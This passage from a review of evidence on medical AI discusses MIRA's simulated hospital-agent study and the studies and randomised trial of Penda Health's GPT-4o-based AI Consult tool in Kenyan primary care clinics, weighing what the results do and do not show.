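The special training may already matter less. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as AMIE on the medicines test, although they received the drug labels directly. In simulated consultations scored by software, AMIE's extra components improved the older Gemini model but added little or nothing to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results are some evidence against the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that specialised systems will do better than general ones, at least when the specialised system is an older general model with added components.

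*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a system that worked inside a copy of a hospital's record software. It could question the patient, order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs and book operations. It used o1-preview, a general model, to plan its steps. The cases came from the records of 574 real patients, but an LLM played each patient and answered from the recorded history.

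MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of the 311 cases that doctors also worked through, compared with 78.1% for four fully qualified specialists. One reason may be that MIRA ordered more blood tests, about 51% of those in the original records compared with about 28% for the specialists, though the specialists ordered slightly more scans. Hospital doctors usually order blood tests in standard bundles, but in this experiment the specialists and MIRA had to select each test individually, which probably reduced the specialists' orders more than MIRA's.

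Every patient in the main test had one of eight diseases, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. The test therefore cannot show MIRA's specificity, for example how often it would correctly rule out appendicitis in someone with a harmless stomach ache. The researchers also removed cases that lacked essential information. A doctor checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, which is encouraging, but 56 patients are too few to rule out uncommon errors.

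### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship. Its software originally used decision trees to remind them of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, helped by other improvements at the clinics. But the decision trees could not cover the wide variety of patients.

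Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o with no extra medical training and with instructions that include local guidelines. It checks the clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to read a red warning before continuing. With an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians who had AI Consult with colleagues who did not, over 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. However, the reviewers worked from the clinicians' notes, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write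 better notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), that randomly assigned 52 of Penda's clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Most of the researchers came from outside Penda. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

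Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Such imbalances can distort the raw totals if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others.

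The adjusted result is the better guide, and it suggests a small benefit or none. The estimate is about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. There was little room for a large benefit because treatment failed for only about 20 patients in 1,000 to begin with, and many common infections clear up even after a wrong diagnosis.

Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes, and experts were more likely to consider their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Experts also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified, so the gap in performance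 between a model alone and a person with a model seems to exist in real clinics too.

Two weeks may also be too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Finding it could change the child's life without affecting whether treatment fails within 14 days. This is a single case, but a longer trial could measure how often such benefits occur.

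### How this compares with the evidence for specialised devices

AI Consult has the most complete evidence of any general model in this section. Its stated use is to check the notes of primary care clinicians, and a randomised trial compared clinicians with and without it and measured what happened to patients. This is far more evidence than Watson for Oncology ever had. But the trial did not show that patients did better, and all 16 clinics belonged to the company that built and adjusted the tool, so no outside clinic has tested it.

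The diagnostic studies mostly had a good reference standard, such as a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis, but they did not measure whether patients benefited. Their evidence from real records is also narrow, because the emergency patients in Brodeur and colleagues' study and the patients behind MIRA's simulations all came from the same Boston hospital. Epic's experience with sepsis is a reason not to assume that those results would hold elsewhere.

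Even with a stated use, AI Consult is harder to validate than IDx-DR because it may have to comment on almost any disease. The Kenyan trial had more than 9,000 patients, but only 59 of them received a malaria drug. Clinicians prescribed it without a positive malaria test to 6 of 30 patients in the group with the tool and 7 of 29 in the group without it. These numbers are consistent with anything from an 83% reduction in the odds of this mistake to more than a tripling. For rarer diseases, even a very large trial would provide almost no evidence of the tool's effect.

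The model can also change. An outside firm locked IDx-DR's software before its trial, while Penda designed AI Consult so it could switch models at any time. GPT-4o was already old when the trial results appeared in June 2026. A newer model would probably have more medical knowledge, but it might give more warnings, or word them in a way that clinicians ignore. Repeating a randomised trial for every new model would take too long. A clinic could instead test each one on a fixed set of past cases, then give it to some clinicians first and compare their patients' results with those of other clinicians' patients.
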